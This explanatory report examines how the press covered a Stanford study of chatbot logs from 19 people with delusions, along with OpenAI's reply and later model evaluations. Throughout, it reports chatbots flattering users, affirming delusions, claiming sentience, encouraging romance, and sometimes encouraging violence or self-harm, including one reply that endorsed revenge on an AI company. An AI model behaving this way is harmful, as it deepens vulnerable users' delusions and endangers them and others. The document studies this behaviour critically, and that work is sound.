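The recruitment probably increased ChatGPT's share as well. Moore and colleagues sought volunteers through public announcements, citing as an example a 2025 Bloomberg feature about ChatGPT and delusions, whose readers would have included people with similar ChatGPT experiences. The team also dropped logs that were hard to process, such as image files. ChatGPT users can export a clean data file, while users of a service without a good export might have had only screenshots to send. Moore and colleagues don't report which products the excluded logs came from, so the size of this effect is unknown.

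The paper charts results separately for GPT-4o and GPT-5, the two OpenAI models it identifies, but says there isn't enough data to draw conclusions about differences between them. The participant table suggests why. One person's log supplied roughly two fifths of the GPT-5 messages, so any distinctive feature of that person's beliefs or habits would look like a feature of the model. Most of the rest came from people who had mainly used GPT-4o and may have brought established delusions and rituals with them when they switched.

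Harrison Dupré reported this limitation but then made a small error. She inferred that the problem wasn't confined to "one specific chatbot" from the finding that GPT-5 also showed sycophancy and delusions. GPT-5 is a second model within the same product, so the study's evidence doesn't extend beyond ChatGPT. Her conclusion is still correct, and her own article supports it better with the case of the man whose delusions involved Meta's chatbot. The Observer's case of Jim, who had been talking to Grok, also supports it.

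A comparison between companies came only in August, with *DelusionEval*. Moore and colleagues replayed the same stretches of conversation to every model, so differences between users could not explain differences in the replies. GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original chats, showed delusional behavior in 50.3% of its new replies, compared with 64.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for one version of xAI's Grok 4.20. On this measure, GPT-4o was not the worst model tested, contrary to what the March coverage might have suggested. Every model family showed at least some of the behaviors, so the general term "chatbots" has more support now than when reporters first used it.

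These scores are still a poor basis for ranking products. Most of the replayed history came from GPT-4o, so other models had to continue from replies they had not written. The authors note that this could push a model into behavior it would rarely show on its own. They also advise against using their analysis of change over time to compare companies' model lines, because the release dates differ.

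The test also ran the models without the rest of the product around them. Delusional behavior appeared in 86.2% of the replies in the original transcripts, compared with 50.3% of GPT-4o's replies on the replay. Some of that gap arose because the original conversations were selected for being bad, but Moore and colleagues also suggest that ChatGPT's hidden instructions, or its memory of earlier conversations, could have made the original replies worse. If so, naming only GPT-4o is also too narrow, because some of the cause would lie in how OpenAI built the product around the model.

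*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit by Peter Kirgis and colleagues, tested that difference directly by comparing the replies people get in a chat app with those developers get through a direct connection to the model. One of the colleagues, Sam Paech, also worked on the Stanford study. Most safety tests use the direct connection, but almost nobody in a delusional spiral does. The audit also found that, within ChatGPT, GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o did.

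## How accurately did the press report the numbers?

Reporters mostly copied the study's figures correctly, but the preprint gives conflicting figures for three of the results they most wanted: how often chatbots were sycophantic, how often they encouraged violence, and how many users expressed romantic interest. Careful reporters could therefore publish different numbers, and several did. When reporters made their own mistakes, they usually attached a correct percentage to the wrong thing, for example by reporting a share of messages as a share of conversations.

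### Where the preprint disagrees with itself

The Register, a British technology news site, quoted the preprint's statement that markers of sycophancy appeared in "more than 80 percent of assistant messages". Briefly's *Chatbots Romeos increase engagement, harm mental health*, an excerpt from The Register's article, includes the same quotation. But the caption of the preprint's main chart and the team's online summary both give the figure as more than 70%. In the summary, Moore and colleagues repeat the first half of the sentence that The Register quoted but leave out the 80% figure.

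The published counts don't settle whether 70% or 80% is right. One message can carry several of the six sycophancy codes, and the paper doesn't report how much the codes overlap. The code for praise or encouragement applies to 65% of chatbot messages, so the total must be at least 65%, which is consistent with either figure. Averaging by participant instead of pooling all the messages probably doesn't explain the gap, because the two methods give nearly the same rate for praise (65% and about 64%) and for the other common codes. The 80% may be left over from an earlier round of labeling with looser cutoffs, but that is a guess. The 70% is safer to quote because it belongs to the chart and the team chose it for the summary.

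The contradiction about violence is easier to resolve. In the results section, the authors write that chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of the cases where a user expressed violent thoughts. The caption of the accompanying chart gives 33.3% for encouragement and 16.7% for discouragement. Undoing the authors' statistical adjustment, which amounts to adding two imaginary cases to the 82 real ones, gives these counts:

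encouraged: 28 / (82 + 2) = 33.3%

discouraged: 14 / (82 + 2) = 16.7%

Without the adjustment, 14 out of 82 is 17%, so the 17% in the text is probably the discouragement rate with the wrong label.

The paper gives two counts for romance, which may both be correct. It states in one place that all 19 logs contained romantic messages from the user, and in another that 15 of the 19 participants expressed romantic interest. An appendix table lists the share of participants with at least five messages of each type, and for users' romantic messages it is 78.9%, or 15 of 19. So apparently 15 participants sent romantic messages repeatedly, and the other four sent between one and four each.

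| Report | Chatbot messages with sycophancy | Cases where chatbots encouraged violence | Users who expressed romantic interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Register, as summarized by aggregators | Over 80% | 17% | Not given |
| New York Post, reposted by Awesome Capital | More than 80% | Roughly a third | All, counting any "romantic or emotional bond" |
| Small, Entrepreneur | More than 70% | 33% | 15 |
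| Patriquin, The Logic | More than 70% | A third | All, counting "kinship" |
| Harrison Dupré, Futurism | More than 70% | 33.3% | Not given |
| Singh, Business Standard | Not given | About 10% | Nearly 80% |

The three reports that give 70% all match the team's summary. The Register evidently worked from the body of the preprint, and it reported the higher figure for sycophancy and a figure for violence that was half the correct one. Both numbers then appeared in daily.dev's *Chatbots Romeos increase engagement, harm mental health*, a summary for programmers, and in *Flattery and Romance* (2026), a rewrite of The Register's story. The Post combined the 80% from the text with the figure of one third from the chart.

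Peer review doesn't seem to have fixed these inconsistencies. A version of the preprint in which the authors thank their reviewers still contains both figures for violence and both counts for romance. The summary page now cites the FAccT version and gives 70%, 33.3% and 15 of 19, but these aren't corrections, because Small had published the same figures in March.

Another error in the paper reached readers unnoticed. The researchers call restating what the user said the most common form of sycophancy, at 36.3% of chatbot messages, but it ranks third in their appendix, behind praise (65.0%) and attributing grand significance (37.5%). Harrison Dupré repeated the claim in Futurism and also wrongly described the "most common" code as one in which chatbots rephrase and extrapolate a user's idea while telling the user how special they are. The paper's summary describes that pattern separately,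 as a combination of several kinds of message. The codebook's definition of restating specifically excludes replies that go well beyond what the user said.

### Percentages attached to the wrong thing

The table below lists the main discrepancies in the coverage. Some are outright errors and some are loose wording that changes the meaning.

| Report | Figure given | Figure in the paper |
|---|---|---|
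| Singh, Business Standard | Chatbots supported violence in about 10% of responses | 33.3% of 82 cases; the 9.9% rate is for self-harm |
| Singh, Business Standard | Chatbots suggested they were conscious in about 20% of romantic exchanges | 21.2% of all chatbot messages |
| Patriquin, The Logic | Chatbots showed signs of delusion in nearly half of conversations | More than 45% of messages, including the users' own |
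| Patriquin, The Logic | Chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of messages | A third of 82 cases |
| O'Donnell, MIT Technology Review | Chatbots claimed sentience in all but one conversation | All but one of 19 participants' logs |
| Harrison Dupré, Futurism | Chatbots claimed sentience in "all 19 conversations" | All but one of 19 logs, which held 4,761 conversations |
| Stanford HAI | 19 conversations studied | 19 people, 4,761 conversations |
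| Small, Entrepreneur | "Insincere flattery" in more than 70% of messages | Any of six codes, including neutral restatement |
| daily.dev | 56% of responses discouraged suicidal thoughts | 56.4% of 69 cases |
| OECD incident entry | Chatbots "often" encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% of 69 cases |

Singh's 10% for violence is the only error in the table that makes the chatbots look much better than they were. The paper's two figures for violence are 17% and 33.3%. The 10% matches the rate for self-harm, which Singh describes one sentence earlier as "a small number of cases". Someone evidently moved the self-harm figure into the sentence about violence, but it could have been the Financial Times, whose report Singh was relaying.

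Singh's claim that romantic discussions often included delusional messages from users has a similar problem. Users may well have expressed delusions at some point in those long conversations, but according to the paper, the odds of a delusional message from a user were 0.4 times the baseline in the three messages after that user expressed romantic interest.

Several writers mixed up logs and conversations. A log is everything one participant submitted, and some logs held hundreds of conversations. Stanford HAI's "19 real conversations", which Stanford University (2026) repeated on its main news site, makes the study sound far smaller than it was. O'Donnell's version, that chatbots claimed sentience in all but one conversation, overstates how often they did so. It would mean 4,760 of the 4,761 conversations, including any short, practical ones. The paper supports only the weaker claim that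 nearly every participant received such messages somewhere in their log.

Harrison Dupré's statement that "all 19" logs contained sentience claims could be right by accident. The paper's "all but one" matches the share of logs with at least five such claims in the appendix, so the remaining log might contain a few too, but fewer than five.

In his opening sentence, Patriquin reports a share of messages as a share of conversations, but one can't be calculated from the other. Far fewer than half of the conversations would be affected if a few very long ones contained most of the delusional messages, while nearly all would be affected if several thousand contained one each. Later in the article he gives the figure in messages, but still attributes all the delusion to the chatbots, although the 45% also includes users' messages.

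His sentence about violence is even less accurate. Taken literally, it refers to a third of all messages, or about 130,000, but the model flagged 179 chatbot messages in the whole collection as encouraging violence.

Confusing "cases" with "responses" can change the result. A case counts toward the 56.4% if even one of the chatbot's next replies discouraged self-harm, which happened in about 40 of the 69 cases. If each case had two replies, between 40 and 80 of the 138 replies discouraged self-harm, or 29% to 58%. A report that "56% of responses" did so is therefore close to the most favorable reading possible.

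### Longer conversations and "7.4 times more likely"

Some of the misleading numbers came from the researchers. Harrison Dupré wrote that claims of sentience and expressions of intimacy each "double user engagement". Jared Moore had told her that conversations tended to be about twice as long after either kind of message. The paper supports that figure for romantic interest. For sentience claims, the results section gives "more than 50% as long", which presumably means more than 50% longer. But a chart caption groups these claims with the messages that predicted a doubling. The word "double" also makes a correlation sound like an effect, as does the Post's statement that emotional bonds "made conversations longer and more intense".

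The doubling applies only to the part of a conversation after the message. *Flattery and Romance* and Singh both imply that whole conversations were twice as long.

A more serious problem affects the claim that a chatbot was "7.4x more likely" to express romantic interest after the user had done so. The phrase is in the paper and the summary, and both daily.dev and *Flattery and Romance* repeated it. The 7.4 is a ratio of odds, and odds differ greatly from probabilities when an event is common. About 21.4% of all chatbot messages expressed romantic interest. Using the authors' method, the baseline chance of at least one such message in any three is:

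1 − (1 − 0.214)³ ≈ 0.51

The baseline probability that the chatbot would express romantic interest was already about 51%, so a probability 7.4 times as high would be impossible. The 7.4 figure applies to the odds. Multiplying the baseline odds of 0.51 to 0.49 by 7.4 gives a probability of about 89%, or about 1.7 times the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that their method probably sets the baseline too high, so the real increase may be larger. The pattern is still strong, but someone who read "7.4 times more likely" would have imagined something quite different from a rise from about half to nearly nine tenths.

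### How broad "sycophancy" and "delusion" were

The Financial Times reported that chatbots supported or validated users in nearly 66% of responses, which Singh's article gave as "nearly two-thirds". Two rates in the paper are close to this: 65.0% of chatbot messages contained praise or encouragement, and chatbots acknowledged the painful feelings behind a suicidal message in 66.2% of cases. Singh's wording refers to responses in general, so the FT's figure almost certainly comes from the first, although the match isn't exact.

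"Supported or validated" is a fair description of that code. It covers remarks like "Great idea", but also reassurance and emotional validation that contain no praise, such as a chatbot comforting someone after a bad day. It is one of the more reliable codes for sycophancy, because human judges agreed with the model on 15 of the 18 messages it had flagged.

Small's phrase "insincere flattery" is much less accurate. The total of more than 70% also includes messages that restate what the user just said to show understanding, and the codebook explicitly includes neutral restatements. A customer service agent who says "so you'd like to change the delivery date" does much the same thing. The model was also bad at identifying these messages, since human judges agreed with only three of the nine it had flagged.

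However, dropping restatement from the definition would not lower the total much. Praise and encouragement alone account for 65%, so if the total is a little over 70%, the other five codes together add only a few percentage points. The 70% is therefore a reasonable measure of how often these chatbots were agreeable, in a broad sense that includes ordinary kindness, but the coding did not measure insincerity.

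The claim that "nearly half of all messages showed signs of delusion" is even less precise. The category contains eight codes, four for users and four for chatbots, and most do not require anyone to endorse a false belief about the world. One covers mystical themes such as awakening or souls. Another covers users who implied that the chatbot had feelings, including by asking a question that assumed it did. A third covers chatbots that claimed abilities they lacked, and human judges confirmed only five of the 14 messages the model had flagged for this.

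Only two of the eight codes use the study's strict definition of a delusion, which is based on shared reality. The model applied them to 27,677 user messages and 59,822 chatbot messages, together 22% of the collection. When Harrison Dupré wrote that nearly half of all messages "contained delusional ideas contrary to shared reality", she applied the strict definition to the broad count. The summary's phrase "signs of delusions" made that mistake easy to make.

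The headline figure of 15.5%, which Singh and the Post both used, is the strict one for users. The Post and Entrepreneur both copied real numbers from the study, but a reader who compared the two outlets could have concluded that one of them had the level of delusion wrong by a factor of three.

### "Often" and the small counts behind it

The phrase "often validate" in the Financial Times's headline is accurate only if it means acknowledging the feelings behind suicidal thoughts, which chatbots did in 47 of the 69 cases. The codebook's name for this kind of reply includes the word "validates", but specifies the user's feelings and "not the act". The codebook also uses the same sample message, which urges a user not to face such thoughts alone, as an example of both validating feelings and discouraging self-harm.

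The OECD's entry says that chatbots often "encouraged or facilitated" self-harm, and that wording has no milder reading. A chatbot encouraged self-harm in about seven cases, which is too few to be called "often" in any reasonable sense.

If the 69 cases were independent, the standard 95% confidence interval around the 9.9% figure would run from about 5% to 20%. The real uncertainty is greater because most of the cases came from a few people and so were not independent.

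The figure for violence has a firmer base, about 28 cases out of 82, but only two of the 19 participants wrote five or more messages expressing violent thoughts. Human judges agreed with the model on three of the ten chatbot messages it had flagged as encouraging violence, the same poor result as for self-harm, and on only three of the ten it had flagged as discouraging violence. Small's observation that chatbots encouraged violence at "double the rate at which they discouraged it" is arithmetically correct, but both rates are unreliable. None of the reports in the first table mentions how often the human judges disagreed with the model.

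The small counts do not all suggest that the press was alarmist. The seven cases can account for only a fraction of the 106 chatbot messages that the model flagged across the whole collection as encouraging or facilitating self-harm. The rest did not immediately follow an explicit suicidal statement. Many of them are probably false alarms, given the judges' verdicts. But the 9.9% covers only what happened immediately after such a statement, so it leaves out any harm a chatbot did at other points.

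### A quotation with the wrong reply

The most vivid exchange in the Post's story does not appear in the paper. In the version reposted by Awesome Capital, a user says that "she" told them to kill some people and that they will try, and the chatbot endorses revenge in what the Post calls a "chilling reply".

Both quotations are in the paper, but in different paragraphs. The paper uses the user's message as an example of violent thoughts and quotes no reply to it. The chatbot's words were a reply to another message, from a user who wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and then take revenge if he still wanted to. The same person could have written both messages, but the paper doesn't show that.

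The real exchange is at least as disturbing as the Post's version, and it shows more about how these conversations work. The chatbot's replies treated the girlfriend as someone who had existed and could return, and encouraged violence on that basis. The Post left out this context, so readers could see that the chatbot had approved of violence but not that it was taking part in a delusion.

### Confusion with other studies

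Another Stanford study of agreeable chatbots was in the news the same month. The security company Malwarebytes covered it on March 31 in *Asking AI for personal advice is a bad idea, Stanford study shows* (2026). Researchers asked 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about personal problems, some of them from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models endorsed the user's behavior 49% more often than humans did. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing potentially harmful actions, a set that included self-harm. In another experiment, talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize.

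The two studies are easy to confuse. Both concern sycophancy, and "47%" could be mistaken for the delusion study's "nearly half". They also appear to share an author, since Myra Cheng, a co-author of the delusion study, led an earlier preprint that matches the advice study's design. Malwarebytes doesn't mix them up, but its article also discusses AI psychosis and people who lost touch with reality, so it would look like coverage of the delusion study to anyone skimming search results.

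The studies support different conclusions. The advice study compared several companies' models with human answers to the same questions, so it can show that chatbots are more agreeable than people. The delusion study had no such comparison but, unlike the advice study, it followed real people over months of conversation.

Confusion with other research may also explain why DevX described the study as a test of chatbots. DevX's examples include users who told a chatbot that they could hear voices. That isn't one of the Stanford study's 28 codes, and the paper's summaries of the 19 logs don't mention it. DevX also refers to several "studies published this month", so its writer may have merged more than one. The article gives no percentages, so its claims are difficult to check against any particular paper.

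The Stanford team did later run a test much like the one DevX described, but released that work, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), in August, about five months after DevX's article.

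## How did OpenAI and other critics answer, and do the objections hold?

OpenAI told the Financial Times, as Singh reported in Business Standard on March 18, that the researchers had studied a small group of users chosen because they had reported harm or delusional exchanges. It said the results did not reflect typical use or the performance of its newest models. The company also said it had supported the research by providing access to its tools but did not necessarily agree with the conclusions. In Singh's account, OpenAI gave no figures of its own and did not dispute that the conversations had taken place.

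The reply apparently appeared nowhere else that week. The New York Post wrote that it had asked OpenAI for comment, and The Logic had received no answer when it published on March 19. A week later, OpenAI also did not respond when The Washington Times (2026) asked about a different study of ChatGPT.

### Does it matter that the participants were chosen for harm?

OpenAI described the sample correctly, and Moore and colleagues had acknowledged the same in their paper. The selection went further than OpenAI's reply suggests, because the team also dropped logs that showed no sign of delusion under its own codes. One of those codes covers treating the chatbot as a person, so the finding that all 19 participants did so partly follows from how the team chose the logs.

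This kind of selection rules out any estimate of risk. A ChatGPT user might want to know how likely harm is once a chatbot starts claiming to be conscious. The logs contain evidence on the reverse question, which is how often chatbots made such claims to people who came to harm. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(harm | behavior) = P(behavior | harm) × P(harm) / P(behavior)

Nearly all the participants received claims of sentience, so the first term on the right is close to 1. The 19 logs contain no data on the other two terms. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one user in 10,000 comes to harm. If one user in ten ever sees such a claim, the risk for those who do is about one in 1,000. If almost everyone sees one, the risk is about one in 10,000, and the claim is not a warning sign.

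Selection is a much smaller problem for claims about what the chatbots wrote. For example, the chatbot's offer of revenge to the man who wanted to kill people at an AI company was dangerous, however rare such replies are. The logs also have some outside support, because journalists had investigated the real events behind several of them and their reporting matched.

The study's percentages fall between these two kinds of claim because, without a comparison group, they can't establish that the chatbots behaved unusually. Etienne Brisson of the Human Line Project told Futurism that the study gives policymakers and clinicians "a documented basis for understanding what is happening to users". That is fair for people like the participants, but not for ChatGPT's users in general.

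The best-known estimates for users in general come from OpenAI. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is the source of the 560,000 figure in Rainforest Journalism Fund's copy of the Observer investigation.

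OpenAI produced these estimates by checking conversations against its own written definitions, without diagnosing anyone. It has since said that they "may significantly change as we learn more". Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, add that the definitions are broad and that some people hold delusional beliefs whether or not they use a chatbot. Readers therefore can't tell from the percentages which cases ChatGPT caused, which it worsened and which coincided with its use. Moore and colleagues also advise caution about any proportion based on automated labeling, which applies to OpenAI's figures as much as to their own.

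OpenAI is right that the study does not describe typical use, but the company itself counts hundreds of thousands of exceptions every week.

Researchers can also look for cases in hospital records, which don't depend on volunteers or OpenAI. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study at one large medical center, where 61% of the cases identified involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. Hospital records leave out people who never go to a hospital, so this method also misses cases, but probably different ones from those the Stanford study missed.

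OpenAI could do more than anyone else to answer its own objection because it holds the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, while the Stanford team had to advertise for volunteers. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymized records of harmful episodes with independent researchers, along with borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. The borderline cases would provide part of the comparison that the study lacks. According to Stanford University, the researchers acknowledge that privacy could be an obstacle, but Moore argues that developers have "a vested interest in addressing this concern".

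Another project could supply the medical information that the Stanford logs lack. In January, UCSF (2026), the University of California's medical campus in San Francisco, announced that its psychiatrists and Stanford scientists would study the chat logs of patients with mental illness, starting later that year. Because the patients would already be known to be ill, the project would not have to rely on participants' own accounts of what had happened to them.

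### Are the newest models different?

OpenAI's point about newer models was also correct but limited. GPT-4o generated most of the messages in the study, and the company had withdrawn it from ChatGPT in February 2026, a month before the paper came out. OpenAI had first tried to retire the model in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced it as the default, but brought it back after users protested. Singh wrote that OpenAI discontinued it "after safety concerns". The Washington Times wrote on March 25 that GPT-4o was still available to users, although OpenAI had already removed it from ChatGPT.

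Only 11.8% of the study's messages with a known model came from GPT-5, too few to show whether it was better than GPT-4o. A study like this will almost always cover older models. The team collected logs from September 2025 to January 2026, but contributors first had to go through a spiral, recognize it as harmful and hear about the project, and by then the company had usually released something newer. If a newer release were enough to dismiss the evidence, no study of real victims could count against a current product. However, researchers can test newer models directly, and several groups have.

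The earliest of these tests gave OpenAI little support. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) used a standard clinical interview to write 79 messages that a person with psychosis might send. They paired each with a similar message that had no psychotic content. On August 28 and 29, 2025, they sent all 158 to three versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o, the paid version of GPT-5, and the free version). Clinicians who didn't know which version had written a reply rated it as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate. In one example, a woman suspected that a clone had replaced her husband, and ChatGPT offered to help her "spot the clues".

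JAMA Psychiatry published the results on March 25, a week after the FT's story. All three versions did far worse on the psychotic messages than on the ordinary ones, and the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o was not statistically significant. Amandeep Jutla of Columbia University, one of the researchers, said this despite OpenAI's claims that GPT-5 was safer. But the test used only 79 psychotic messages per version, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

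News reports gave different odds ratios for these results. *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) cites Jutla's figures of about 26 for the free version and about 8 for paid GPT-5. The Washington Times gave 43 for the free version, 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5, and used 26 for ChatGPT as a whole. Both accounts confuse odds with probabilities, as coverage of the Stanford study's 7.4 figure did. In both, the free version was the worst, which matters because, by Jutla's figures, ChatGPT had 900 million users and only 50 million subscribers.

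The test had two important limits. It started a new conversation for each message, whereas delusional spirals develop over hundreds, so it may have understated the problem. It also predates the safety changes that OpenAI announced in October 2025. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* reported OpenAI's claim that the changes had cut undesired responses by 65% to 80% in conversations about psychosis, mania, self-harm and emotional dependence. OpenAI said it had consulted more than 170 mental health professionals and now routed high-risk conversations to safer models.

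Nicholls and colleagues, at the City University of New York and King's College London, tested longer conversations after those changes. One researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The team then gave the resulting 116-turn conversation to five models as if each had written the chatbot's side. They tested each model with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116, using up to 16 risky messages, including one in which Lee proposed stopping his psychiatric medication. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risk and safety, without knowing which model had written it.

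GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, had an average risk score of 0.12, against 1.51 for GPT-4o. When Lee asked for help with a letter to his family about the simulation, GPT-5.2, given the full history, declined to present his beliefs as true and suggested a letter about feeling overwhelmed and needing support. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, while GPT-5.2 became safer as the history grew. The test used the original GPT-4o from May 2024, before the updates that made it more sycophantic, so the version behind many of the Stanford logs could have done even worse.

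The researcher had created the chat history in September 2025 with the first version of GPT-5, in the ordinary ChatGPT app. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed that it was becoming conscious. So at least once, GPT-5 behaved much like the chatbots in the Stanford logs, a few weeks after Jutla's group had found it no better than GPT-4o. The improvement seems to have come between September and December, which fits the timing of OpenAI's October changes.

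Among other companies' new models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored about as well as GPT-5.2, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had higher risk scores than GPT-4o, although the differences were not statistically significant. Luke Nicholls told 404 Media that it was reasonable to hold AI labs to better safety practices now that progress had shown this to be feasible. OpenAI's defense therefore also counts somewhat against the company. If its newer models can resist a delusion after 116 turns, then what happened in the Stanford logs was not an unavoidable result of how chatbots work, though this does not show that OpenAI knew how to prevent it in 2024.

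*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) found less improvement. The researchers sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated man who is sleeping badly and gradually becomes psychotic. Four trained psychology students judged when each model began to treat the situation as a possible mental health problem. Both versions of GPT-5.1 did so earlier than GPT-4o, but not consistently until the fourth week or just before it. Neither ever suggested that the man take a break from the chatbot.

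Whether a chatbot should suggest this is partly a matter of judgment. Sterna and colleagues also criticize Claude Haiku 4.5 for treating the man as ill and sending him away too early, on the third day. But GPT-5.1 offered plenty of comfort and presented itself as a continuing source of help to someone whose delusions increasingly involved AI. The Stanford logs contain a more severe form of the same problem.

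Moore and colleagues later replayed real conversations in a test called *DelusionEval*, which is the most direct answer to OpenAI because it uses the participants' own messages. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model tested, showed delusional behavior in 15.6% of its replies and facilitated harm in fewer than 1%. In the conversations chosen for testing harm, it discouraged harm in 63.2% of its replies, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots.

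| Test | When run | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | August 2025 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | No significant difference |
| Sterna and colleagues | November–December 2025 | GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 | First saw a possible mental health problem on day 22, against day 7 or 14 |
| Nicholls and colleagues | December 2025 | GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 | Average risk of 1.51 against 0.12, out of 3 |
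| Moore and colleagues | Released August 2026 | GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 | Delusional behavior in 50.3% of replies against 15.6% |

The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is a reduction of about 69%. Romantic, friendly and similar relationship messages fell by the same proportion, from 36.0% to 11.1%. Both reductions are within the 65% to 80% that OpenAI claimed for its October changes, although the company measured something different and compared different versions. Sycophancy fell less, from 35.5% to about 21%.

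Newer models aren't always safer. GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model in mid-2024, did worse on the same test than GPT-4 Turbo, the model it replaced, which showed delusional behavior in 32.3% of its replies. OpenAI has also released models since GPT-5.4, and none of these four tests covers them.

Tests of long conversations gave conflicting results. GPT-5.2 became safer as Lee's history grew, but GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behavior when Moore and colleagues added earlier messages from the real logs. This may be because Lee's conversation escalates steadily until almost any reader would be alarmed, while real conversations move between ordinary tasks, affection and grand theories, with fewer obvious warning signs. If so, the result from the real logs better reflects what happens to actual users.

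Nicholls and colleagues also raise a criticism that applies to the Stanford team's methods. They cite research finding that language models rate other models' replies too generously and miss failures that human experts catch. In the original study, the labeling model's errors were mostly in the opposite direction. The concern is greater for *DelusionEval* because its judge was GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that might rate replies from OpenAI models too highly. The agreement figures quoted for the judge come from the original study, where a Gemini model did the labeling. But the human raters in New York and London also found a large improvement, so bias in the judge probably doesn't explain much of it.

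Moore and colleagues, in turn, note that Nicholls and colleagues relied on a single invented conversation, and argue that simulations may not accurately reproduce what real users write. Both criticisms are reasonable, and it is useful that the two groups reached similar conclusions about OpenAI's models with such different methods.

Some of the evidence offered in support of the Stanford study is weak too. Teloslab, a small evaluation lab, ran scripted conversations with 13 models and reported in *Controlled Evaluation Confirms What Stanford Observed in the Wild* that GPT-4.1, for instance, encouraged users' romantic interest 90% of the time. That figure is based on 20 messages scored by one AI judge, and the lab had not yet checked those scores against a second judge. The lab also wrote that Stanford's "central reference case" involved Gemini, although the Stanford researchers identified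 no Google product in the logs. The scripted conversations may have revealed real faults in the models, but they do not confirm the Stanford findings.

### Peer review and funding

On March 23, MIT Technology Review reported that the paper had not been peer-reviewed. That may have been true of the version its reporter saw, but it is now out of date. In a later copy, Moore and colleagues thank three anonymous reviewers and a meta reviewer, who weighs the other reviewers' reports. They now list the paper in the proceedings of FAccT 2026.

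Peer review left conflicting figures in the paper, and acceptance at a computer science conference doesn't mean that psychiatrists have endorsed it. But the study has had more scrutiny than most in this field, since many academic papers on "AI psychosis" are only preprints, as McGill University's science office cautions.

Unusually, OpenAI helped pay for research that embarrassed it. Moore and colleagues disclose the model credits from OpenAI and Google and the gift from OpenAI, but don't say how large the gift was. OpenAI's reply, as Singh relayed it, mentioned only access to its tools. The company later supported *DelusionEval* through a grant program for research on mental health and AI, and Google supported it through an academic program. *DelusionEval* states that the funding does not imply endorsement by either company. OpenAI told the FT much the same in March. Funding without endorsement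 is normal in independent research and is not evidence against the findings.

The paper shows little sign that money from OpenAI made the researchers gentler on ChatGPT. It names GPT-4o and quotes some of its worst replies. Other support could raise the opposite suspicion, that they were too harsh. Moore holds a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and the Human Line Project, another campaigning group, referred many of the participants. The team has published its codebook and labeling tool, so other researchers can check how it defined each behavior, but they can't recheck most of the labels because the full logs remain private to protect the people in them.

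## What did the study settle in the dispute over "AI psychosis"?

The Stanford logs show fairly convincingly that chatbots took an active part in these 19 users' delusions. They can't show whether the same people would have become deluded without a chatbot, which is what researchers mostly disagree about.

### The competing explanations

Some researchers argue that chatbots can start delusions in people with no history of them. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) reported the case of a 26-year-old woman who had never been psychotic until she stayed up talking to ChatGPT about her dead brother. Their best argument comes from her chat logs, in which ChatGPT helped to build her delusion. By contrast, a television contributes nothing to a patient's belief that it is sending secret messages. They claim only that chatbots can start delusions this way, not that it is common.

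A more common view is that chatbots amplify delusions that are already forming or that a person was prone to. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raised the possibility of chatbot-related delusions in 2023. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he argued that chatbots tend to validate whatever a user believes, which is dangerous for someone who already has a delusion or is developing one. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) fits this into the stress-vulnerability model, a standard account in psychiatry in which illness appears when stress acts on an existing predisposition, and treats the chatbot as a new source of stress.

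The third view is that AI is a new theme in an old illness. Moore and colleagues note that a psychiatric paper from 1919 described patients who believed a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. Radio and television later appeared in delusions too. In a 2025 commentary, Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson took this view and argued that "AI psychosis" was not a new threat. Many chatbot users would also develop psychosis by coincidence. For illustration, if 20 in every 100,000 people had a first psychotic episode each year, that would be 180,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

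Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, distinguishes AI from the older technologies it has been compared with. He told Scientific American, for *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, that AI is interactive and reinforces what users believe, and that this feedback loop could "deepen and sustain delusions in a way we have not seen before".

All three explanations could be right about different people. Whether a chatbot started a delusion or amplified one also depends on what counts as a vulnerability. Pierre and colleagues list possible hidden risk factors that include lost sleep, caffeine, recent stress and a willingness to suspend disbelief, as well as undiagnosed mood disorders and a family history of psychosis. Almost everyone has at least one of these, so if they all count, the claim that chatbots harm only vulnerable people is almost impossible to disprove.

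### Why the researchers disagree about the name

Moore and colleagues preferred the broader term "AI delusions" because "AI psychosis" was a poor fit for what they could observe. Besides delusions, psychosis often involves hallucinations, disorganized thinking and trouble functioning. A chat log may show little of these, although a delusion can be visible in a single message. Their other reason was that delusions vary widely in theme, in how firmly people hold them and in how much distress they cause.

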